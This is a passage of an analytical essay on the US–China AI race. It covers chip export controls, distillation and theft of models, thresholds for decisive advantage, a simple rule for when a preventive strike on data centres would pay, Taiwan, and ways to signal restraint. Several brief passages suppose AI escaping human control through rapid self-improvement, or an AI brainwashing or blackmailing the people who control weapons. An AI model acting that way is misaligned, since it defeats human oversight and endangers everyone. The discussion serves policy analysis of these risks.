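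Chip production moves even more slowly. A country is safe from other countries' export rules only if it makes its own chips. The United States is only partly safe, because Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in America but relies on factories in Taiwan to make them. China is building up its own industry. The memory maker CXMT, for instance, aims to have 30 percent of the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, by 2030, though memory is only one part of an AI system.

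A country can also trail at the frontier but match its rival in everyday use. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the Stanford figures, but China led in research publications and in robots. Low prices help Chinese models spread. AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming assistant, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one.

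The armed forces are the hardest to compare. A model in a company's data centre is of no use to a navy until someone connects it to sensors, trains crews and persuades commanders to trust it. Neither military budgets nor public test scores show how far that work has gone. The commercial lag is therefore a rough guide to what each military could have, and may not reflect what it has now.

### What narrows the lead

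The cheapest way to catch up with a rival is distillation, in which developers put many questions to a stronger model and train their own on its replies. They can collect the replies through the rival's public service, but they learn only from what the public version will answer. Kimi K3 may be an example. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that it was the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Yet it did poorly on the hardest cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards on cyber tasks, so an imitator would learn little about attacks from them. If that is right, copying closes the gap more slowly in the skills that matter most to a military than in ordinary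 ones.

A trained model is a file of numbers, and whoever steals the file gets the whole model, including abilities the company never offered to the public, though the thief still needs the chips to run it. The lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows again as the owner trains something better, unless the thief has also learned how the owner trains its models. A lead that rests on a few files is therefore more fragile than a lead in steel mills was.

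Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to everyone at once, and AISI stresses that the developer can never take it back. Publication has narrowed the American lead less than one might expect, because American companies have not published their best models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored about 141 on Epoch's index, while a model Alibaba had published the month before scored about 146. Publication by Chinese companies has probably mattered more, because it lets dozens of them build on each other's work and gives third countries a model only months behind the frontier. This is another reason to doubt that the world will have only two AI powers for long, at least if power comes from models more than from chips.

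### What widens it

The American government's main tool for keeping the lead is export controls on chips. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that regulates exports, added to these controls with a rule on advanced computing and chip-making, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that by 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated.

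These rules governed where chips went, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting time on chips in a third country. Other chips leaked directly, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips turned up in a data centre that China Telecom used.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against renting advanced computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in one of those countries. Data centres that already sell this much have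 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

The threshold is low, at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together they can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run uses a third of that capacity, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would need six months, and one the size of Grok 4 would need more than 60 years. Renting below the threshold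 is enough for experiments and a modest model, but far too little for the largest models.

It is uncertain whether the rule will widen the gap much. It bans nothing outright, and BIS will decide on licences case by case. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many separate sites. That would be awkward for training a single large model but usable for serving customers. The rule also formally cancels the Biden government's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and which would have controlled exports of some models' weights. Ahmed suggests that the rental curbs and American companies' new defences against copying could together stretch the Chinese lag to as much as nine months, only one month more than CAISI's current estimate.

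Chip controls also affect the future more than the present, because they leave in place the chips already in China and the models Chinese companies have already trained. Distillation can work within weeks of a rival's release and theft can work in a day, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Epoch's estimate of China's AI lag ranged from four to 14 months over three years, so a government that builds a factory in response to today's gap may find that the gap has doubled or nearly vanished by the time the factory opens.

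### Companies hold the lead

An "American lead" means the lead of a few American companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States against a changing group of dozens in China. The leading company's best model may be a year ahead of China's best while the version the Pentagon has bought is only level with it. Washington can also lose ground without any Chinese progress if a company delays a release, withdraws a product or refuses a military contract. With dozens of developers, China is less exposed to a failure at any one of them, but its chips and skilled engineers are spread more thinly, and the limits on renting make that harder to fix.

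## Deciding what level of AI would be decisive

A nuclear bomb either explodes or fails to, and after Hiroshima both Washington and Moscow knew that the weapon had changed the balance of power. AI, by contrast, improves gradually, and nobody can say which improvement, if any, would give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on the other even if the other has nuclear weapons. An analyst who wants to know whether an eight-month lead is dangerous therefore has to guess at a capability threshold, a level of AI ability beyond which the balance of power would change sharply.

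Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual guess for the decisive level, but it is a poor yardstick, partly because writers define it so differently. It roughly means AI that matches or beats people at almost all mental work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, uses the term differently from one contributor to the next. AI could also match people at office work without helping anyone defeat a nuclear power.

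Nuclear weapons were a threshold that everybody recognised, but crossing it first did not bring the United States lasting dominance. According to *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), in which the Washington think tank CNAS argues for a larger American lead in AI, America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate.

### The candidates

Writers most often name three abilities as possibly decisive: finding a rival's hidden missiles, breaking into its networks at will, and automating AI research.

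In one of the papers in the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state could escape the threat of retaliation only with a first strike that destroys all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. Anything less would leave the rival able to destroy cities. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. So AI would not be decisive just by making one country vastly richer.

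Finding an enemy's hidden missiles would help a country only if it could then destroy nearly all of them at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Fearon doubts that any AI could make a leader confident that such an attack would work.

Breaking into networks looks more plausible, because the best American models can already get through most of a simulated attack. A military network with alert defenders would be harder to break into. Fearon points out that disabling a rival's nuclear command system would only be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate those systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. Fearon is less sure about conventional forces. If only one side could repair all its own weaknesses and shut down the other's communications, it might gain a great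 deal, at least in the short run. If both sides could break in, neither would trust its own equipment, and commanders might become more reluctant to start a conflict.

An analyst has to ask what an AI advantage would decide. Fearon accepts that whoever first uses AI well on the battlefield may be able to take or hold marginal territory, and he mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI lead could settle a war over Taiwan without letting either country dictate terms to the other.

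His argument has two weak points. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers this far-fetched. He also expects a threatened state to respond by hiding its weapons better or finding new ways to deliver them, which takes time. His argument would be less reassuring if an AI lead grew faster than a navy could build submarines.

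### How a small lead could grow

Automating AI research matters because it could turn a lead of months into one so large that the leader gains the other abilities too, a process that writers call an intelligence explosion. The automation itself would not hurt a rival directly.

In a hypothetical race, the leader is six months ahead and each new model takes six months to build. If nothing changes, the follower always stays one model behind. But suppose each model does enough of the research to halve the time needed to build the next. The leader's next four models then take six months, three months, six weeks and about three weeks. When the leader finishes the fourth, after about 11 months, the follower, on the same schedule six months late, is still working on the first.

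But the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. If each model takes a fifth longer to build than the one before, the follower is never more than one model behind, and the two countries are level for a growing share of the time. Whether a small lead can become decisive depends largely on which of these grows faster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, lean towards the slower scenario but don't claim to know. They argue that adding computing power and data brings diminishing gains, so catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, and that followers can also train on the outputs of the leader's models. They grant that AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, and that the gains from these discoveries may not diminish in the same way.

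They also question how far ahead a country would have to be to dominate its rival. It may take a model at level 30 to dominate one at level 15, while a rival at level 29 might be quite safe. In that case, even the four-model gap in the hypothetical race might not be enough. People who want to race seem to imagine instead that some level of AI beats every weaker system, including the one just below it. A long lead would also be hard to keep. AI companies generally stand at two or three on a five-step cybersecurity scale, where five means holding off a determined attack by the best-equipped states. A rival that feared defeat could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre.

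Their reply to the intelligence explosion is less convincing for this purpose. They say very fast self-improvement makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That is a good reason not to race, but it does little for stability, because a government might gamble on keeping control and its rival would have to worry that the gamble would succeed.

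The public record to mid-2026 shows no runaway leader. If one company's research advances had begun to speed up its further research, that company should have pulled ahead of the others, but the lead kept changing hands. However, if a company kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research, the public record might not show its lead until late.

A country would also have to turn its AI's abilities into power. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Fearon similarly argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories build the drones and units learn to use them. Software for breaking into networks needs no factory, so if self-accelerating research ever made a small lead dangerous, the danger would probably appear first in cyberattacks.

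### When experts expect it

Forecasts in the RAND collection of when AGI would arrive differ by almost three decades. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. The political scientist Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away, between 2040 and 2055.

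Company heads, who had products to sell, gave earlier dates. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that human-level AI was probably three to five years off.

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Brundage leaves robots out, while Mueller requires a system that can improve itself and create its own applications. A forecast that names a task and a date, as Brundage's does, is more useful to an analyst because it can be checked. His deadline is about a year away.

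For two rivals, the spread of forecasts matters more than the average. Someone who gave Brundage, Mueller and Kreps equal weight would have to plan for a one-in-three chance of reaching a threshold by the end of 2027, which is too soon to redesign a missile force. If one government believes the early date and the other believes the late one, the first will treat as an emergency what the second considers a research programme.

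### What each government thinks the prize is

With AI, as in 1914, leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Mueller notes that a disarming strike may be a technical fantasy, but a government that thinks its rival is about to manage one may still act.

American officials have often talked as if the AI race had a finish line. In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. CNAS says both governments see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage. But military uses of AI range from logistics to autonomous weapons, and a government can believe they may be decisive without expecting AGI to settle the contest.

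There is little evidence that Beijing is racing for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign of such a race in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. A state that expected one project to be decisive would presumably gather its chips and engineers in one place and keep the results secret. China instead has many competing developers that publish their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that the United States was not in a real race in 2025 either, because its government had put little money into frontier models and researchers still moved freely between laboratories.

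*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 opinion essay in the Cairo Review, describes the leading Chinese AI companies as civilian firms with civilian aims and few or no military ties. Its author thinks officials in Beijing know the American theory of decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies. The author opposes American chip controls and CNAS wants a larger American lead, so neither source is neutral. Still, China's aim in 2025 looks more like wide use of AI than a race for AGI.

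A third possibility, which Mueller suggests, is that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results by espionage and then put them to better use. This fast-follower strategy is hard to tell from racing to be first, because both involve seeking chips, building data centres and studying American models closely.

Two governments that want different things should have less to fight over, but their goals may converge. If Washington mistakes China's build-up for a race and speeds up, Beijing may conclude that the Americans know something it doesn't and start racing too. The essay in The Cairo Review warns of a worse outcome, in which Beijing comes to believe that American companies are close to AGI using Taiwanese chips and moves against an island it would otherwise have left alone.

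### A shared danger with an unknown edge

A threshold could also endanger both sides, such as a level of ability at which people can no longer control AI. Two rivals might then want to stop short of it together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used a game to study how groups behave when they don't know where such a danger begins. The researchers had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

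Their 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip handed in paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group handed in too few, each player lost about €15, which came out of a separate fund if necessary. Players first announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge, then decided privately how many chips to hand in.

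When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, none of the 20 groups did. These groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80. More than three-quarters of their players gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of players who knew the threshold kept their pledges.

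The collapse follows from the payoffs. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one more chip cuts the risk of the €15 loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together, so everyone gains if everyone buys, but each player does better by leaving it to the others. If the range is only 10 chips, one chip cuts the risk by ten percentage points. It is then worth €1.55 to the buyer alone, which is more than it costs.

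By this reckoning cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, checked this with 500 students, again in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game:

| Chips needed | What the ten groups achieved |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 4 made sure of avoiding it; the other 6 had at least a 30 percent chance |
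| 140 to 160 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it; one group cut the risk by 7 percent |

The 16-chip limit would be the same for two players as for ten, because each player compares only their own cost with their own risk. A smaller group should be less likely to include someone who badly breaks a pledge. In the 2012 games with a known threshold, two of 200 players did so, and each made their group fail. At that rate, a group of ten has about a one-in-ten chance of including such a player, and a pair has about a one-in-fifty chance. Two states can also watch each other for years and retaliate, which the students in the games could not do.

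Other differences make the games a less reassuring guide. Players did just as well when the size of the loss was uncertain, but the loss was always at least €10, more than the €6 that a fair share of the chips cost. Governments disagree about whether an AI disaster would happen at all, so this result may not mean that Washington and Beijing could avoid one without agreeing on how bad it would be.

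The students also all lost together, whereas Washington may think that crossing a threshold wins the contest. If it does, knowing exactly where the threshold lies may make matters worse, because the leader would know when to speed up and the follower would know when to strike. Better knowledge helps only if both sides see the same danger. Even a vague danger is better for cooperation than none, however. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes later experiments in which groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing no threshold.

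### Whether the uncertain years are the worst

Kreps and Brundage draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when each government knows that something important is coming but cannot tell how close the other is. Rivals in that position assume the worst, as she thinks the superpowers did over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She thinks moving through this period faster would be safer, provided each side can track the other's progress through published tests and the size of its computing facilities. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival will interpret their moves.

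Brundage sees speed as the danger. Companies once held new models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks to test them, partly because of competition. Nuclear strategists had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, whereas the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months.

Their disagreement is partly about when AGI will arrive. Shortening the wait has obvious appeal if AGI is 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps assumes, but there is hardly any wait left to shorten if it arrives by 2027, as Brundage predicted.

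Her historical example also weakens her argument. The crises she lists came after the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, when both sides knew what the weapon was but were still unsure how many the other had and what it intended. AI may never have a clear moment of arrival, in which case racing ahead would not end the uncertainty.

Her remedy needs openness, but a race gives companies and governments reasons to hide their work. Partial openness may not be enough either. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, every group still fell short of the threshold when the range of its possible values was narrowed from 100 chips to 20. Published tests, one of the signals Kreps relies on, are much less precise than that, as the conflicting estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag show.

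## Testing whether either side gains by striking first

A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage may consider using force to stop it. It could do so without nuclear weapons, by firing missiles at data centres, blockading the factories that supply chips, or breaking into the rival's networks. Such an attack is preventive because the attacker fears a stronger rival in a few years, whereas a preemptive attacker expects the other side to strike within hours or days. Preemption happens in crises, but a preventive attack can come in a calm year, so either AI power may see an advantage in striking first even when the two have no pressing quarrel.

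### Why a rising state's promise is worth so little

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement is that a state may be unable to commit itself to it. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but without a world government nobody can hold it to the promise. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that this problem alone can cause a war if power shifts far and fast enough, even when both sides know everything about each other.

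Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and the winner would take everything from then on. One state is declining, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 30 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. To keep the peace, its rival can offer at most the whole 100 this year. Next year the declining state could insist on no more than 20, the value to it of fighting then (0.3 × 100 − 10). Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to it, which is less than 130, so it fights now.

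Both states would do better than they would by fighting if they split the total over the two years, with 135 going to the declining state and 65 to the rising state, which expects only 50 from the war. But the rising state would then have to hand over at least 35 next year, when nothing could make it hand over more than 20.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, it could count on 40 next year. Peace would then be worth up to 140, and the state would have no reason to fight. In this model, only a sudden shift makes war worthwhile for the declining state, so it matters whether AI research can speed itself up. Open tracking of progress, which Kreps hopes will calm the two governments, would help with exaggerated fears. But if tracking showed clearly that a government's rival was about to pull away, that government would have a firmer reason to attack.

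### A rule for deciding whether a strike pays

An analyst can put the attacker's choice into one line. A strike pays if

s × p × L > c + e × N

Here s is the chance that the strike works, p is the chance that the rival would otherwise win a decisive advantage, and L is how bad that would be. On the other side, c is the direct cost of the strike, e is the chance that it leads to nuclear war, and N is how bad a nuclear war would be. The units are arbitrary, but L, c and N must use the same scale.

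Suppose a strike has an even chance of working (s = 0.5), being dominated is as bad as a nuclear war (L and N are both 100), the direct cost is 2, and the risk of nuclear war is one in ten. The right-hand side is then 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. The left-hand side is 10 if the government thinks its rival has a 20 percent chance of winning a decisive advantage, and 15 if it thinks the chance is 30 percent. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if the government puts that chance above 24 percent.

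Nobody can estimate p well enough to tell 20 percent from 30. The experts in the RAND collection disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. Two advisers reading the same intelligence reports could easily put p on opposite sides of the threshold.

The break-even point moves a great deal with the other estimates. This table keeps L, N and c as they were:

| Chance that the strike works | Nuclear risk 2% | Nuclear risk 10% | Nuclear risk 50% |
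|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 48% | never pays |
| 50% | 8% | 24% | never pays |
| 90% | 4% | 13% | 58% |

The decision to strike depends just as much on how bad a government thinks nuclear war and domination by its rival would be. If it thinks nuclear war would be ten times as bad as domination, it would not strike at a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war, even if it were certain the rival would win. If it thinks domination would be twice as bad as nuclear war, it would strike at the same risk given a 12 percent chance of the rival winning.

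### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a successful strike as final, but a strike may only delay the rival. If the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage is 30 percent without a strike and still 10 percent after a successful one, the strike lowers that chance by only 20 percentage points, which is too little to justify it in the example. A strike might even backfire if the victim rebuilt in secret and put far more money into the effort.

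This calculation also compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually wait. Suppose p is 30 percent today, so that a strike is worth 15 − 12 = 3, and that in a year the government will learn whether p is really 60 percent or zero, each equally likely. If it waits, it will strike only if p is 60 percent, when the gain is 0.5 × 60 − 12 = 18. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 9, three times the gain from striking now. But if the rival spends the year moving its computers underground and the strike's chance of success falls to 20 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 60 − 12 = 0, and the government does better to strike at once. This may be why RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (roughly, "Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") predicts that uncertainty will increase the pressure to act in some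 cases and discourage leaders from taking great risks in others.

The rule treats the rival only as a target, but the rival can change every number in it. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, names three ways to avert a preventive attack. A state can harden and hide its facilities, which lowers s. It can threaten retaliation, which raises c and e × N, though the threat is weak against sabotage that nobody can trace. Or it can offer reassurance, such as openness or shared technology, which lowers the attacker's estimate of p or L. A state that fears its rival can also reduce L itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, and care more about avoiding disaster than about winning the race.

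Finally, the people who supply the estimates have biases. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the US government on the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Skipping those procedures could remove a chance for someone to question the estimates.

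### How Washington left China's bomb alone

The United States has considered striking first against China before. By 1963 American intelligence knew that China was working on a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as one of the gravest dangers of the decade, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up options for stopping it, including sabotage, blockade and air attack. That July, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman, in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, sounded out Khrushchev on whether he would act against China's programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

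After Kennedy's death the analysis became calmer. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in the spring of 1964 that an attack would put the Chinese plants out of operation for a few years at best, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify large political costs or military risks. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation, and he accepted their view. They still wanted to approach Moscow again. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, who treated a Chinese bomb as something both countries would have to accept. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

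In the rule's terms, L was smaller than Kennedy had feared, and s was low, probably lower than Washington knew. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but the debris showed that the bomb was made of uranium, which they had not thought China could yet produce in sufficient quantity. China had no nuclear weapons of its own, so the risk of nuclear war came only through the Soviet Union, but Washington still did not strike.

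This evidence is encouraging, with two qualifications. The advisers could accept a Chinese test partly because China would need years to build a large arsenal afterwards, which gave them time to reconsider. A fast-moving AI programme might not allow that. The advisers would also have looked closely at attacking the nuclear plants if the United States had found itself fighting China for some other reason. The case for a strike would then have been stronger, because Washington would already have been facing much of the harm a strike would bring.

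### Reasons to doubt that either would strike

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races may be overtaken, may set off a war, or may lose control of the AI. However, they give several reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and they find it hard to imagine either government doing that.

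But they don't rule it out. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also say that if each side had secretly broken into the other's networks, both might be overconfident and enter a war expecting to win.

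The nuclear argument seems the strongest of their reasons for doubt. The argument from complacency is already weakening. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommended that Washington rehearse the circumstances in which it would step in to keep China from reaching AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, included military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to study, along with the risk that they would start a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called the idea of such strikes "the height of recklessness". Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, so he recommends planning for an attack whose main justification he questions. A public database of AI incidents recorded the report under a headline that left out the conditions, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Officials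 in Beijing may well have read the report as a proposal for strikes too.

Data centres have also become wartime targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

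This second finding suggests that the leader is more likely to strike first. A state that already has AGI knows its value and may have new tools that make an attack more likely to succeed. It is also the declining state in Powell's sense, since it is about to lose its monopoly. American companies are ahead, so Washington is the more likely attacker. One reassuring precedent is that the United States did not use its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 to stop the Soviet programme, although some Americans urged it to.

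The answer still depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summed up RAND's work on whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It also noted that when advisers explain to leaders how much AI could change the world, they may help them prepare but may also raise their estimates of p and L.

### Taiwan's chip plants

A country could also slow its rival's AI by disrupting its chip supply, without attacking its data centres directly. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), most fabrication and packaging of AI chips still happens in Taiwan, and moving it to the United States would take years. China claims the island, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

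An attack on Taiwan would bring Beijing something it wants for reasons unrelated to AI, and that gain belongs on the left-hand side of the rule. In the first example, with p at 20 percent, the strike fell short by 2 points. If Beijing valued control of Taiwan at more than 2 points, the same calculation would favour war. Fear of American AI could therefore contribute to a war without being strong enough to cause one by itself, because it would add to a temptation that already exists.

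American export controls may also give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. A war that wrecked the island's chip factories would once have cut off China's own supply of advanced chips, but the fewer of those chips China can buy, or rent through third countries, the less it has to lose. New factories in America would reduce what Beijing could gain by cutting off the island, but they would also give Washington less reason to defend it. Until those factories are finished, Beijing might think its opportunity to act is shrinking.

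Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would be a poor way to stop an AI breakthrough, though, because it would leave untouched every chip already installed in American data centres. If a company were close to an AI that could improve itself, the chips it had would probably matter more than those it was due to receive in two years. An attack therefore makes most sense to a government that expects a long contest, and such a government also has time to look for a less dangerous option. RAND treats the risk of nuclear escalation as inherent in any war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

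The exception that Washington's advisers made in 1964 would also apply to a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons. With both sides already fighting, each would have to decide whether to attack the other's data centres.

### Convincing a rival that it would not be dominated

If the root of the problem is that a rising state cannot bind itself, the remedy would be a way for it to do so. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that both sides rely on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other's AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly assure other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. They call such a threat "trampling".

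There are two main difficulties. First, a loss that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and strong. Second, intentions change. A new president may not keep a predecessor's sincere promise, and power may change the people who hold it.

Patell and Guest then adapt Fearon's work on signals. In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The state sends a costly signal of good intentions, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the state acquires overwhelming power.

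Suppose that dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 20. In that case, a state could not prove its good faith just by spending money. A restrained state would spend up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 120 because it would also gain the chance to dominate.

A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise works better. An aggressive state would still gain 70 by breaking its promise if the penalty were 30, but it would keep the promise if the penalty were above 100. The rival would then no longer need to know which kind of state it faced.

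It is hard to find a penalty that large. The usual one is damage to America's reputation, but voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country needs other countries' good opinion less. Patell and Guest suggest letting another country hold something the United States values. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States struck first. They also consider weapons built so that they cannot fire first, and automatic shutdowns of American systems after an American first strike. They admit that no government would now come close to accepting these ideas, and that nobody knows how to make some of them work. A host country might also hesitate to destroy the chips of a state that had just become dominant.

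Their more conventional proposals are easier to adopt but weaker. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave, and Congress could take back more control over the use of force. Either step would give some evidence of American intentions, but the first is limited because users can often get models to do what their developers forbade. The second would go against recent practice, since the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

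However, Patell and Guest don't think the United States has to remove every doubt. Beijing may be unsure that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that America will get one, and that America would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The strike rule can include the chance of that last step, q, by multiplying the left-hand side by it. In the example with p at 30 percent, the rule no longer favors a strike once Beijing puts q below 80 percent. With q at 50 percent, the left-hand side is 7.5 and the right-hand side is 12. Modest measures could lower q that far even if none of them would convince a suspicious general.

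This is the most useful part of their argument, but it rests on a promise of restraint that means only leaving the other state in existence. A dominant America could still dictate terms on trade or Taiwan, and Beijing might count that as a large part of the loss. The promise also would not reassure a government that mainly feared an American company losing control of its AI, since a promise about intentions does not cover accidents.

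American leaders have also been sending the opposite signal. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration describes its goal as global dominance in AI. Companies add to this impression, whether or not they mean to. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a game-playing system built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

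Their proposals address only the United States, because they think it is more likely to lead. If China pulled ahead, it would find the task harder in one respect, because some of the American measures depend on a legislature that can defy the president and a press that would report a broken promise, and China can offer neither as a guarantee.

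## Looking for an equivalent of the nuclear second strike

A state that cannot trust its rival's promises can still be safe if it can retaliate after the rival's worst attack. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this ability for decades. AI could undermine it by making nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy. There might also be an AI equivalent, if a country that fell behind in AI could punish the leader for using its lead.

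### Why small nuclear leads stopped mattering

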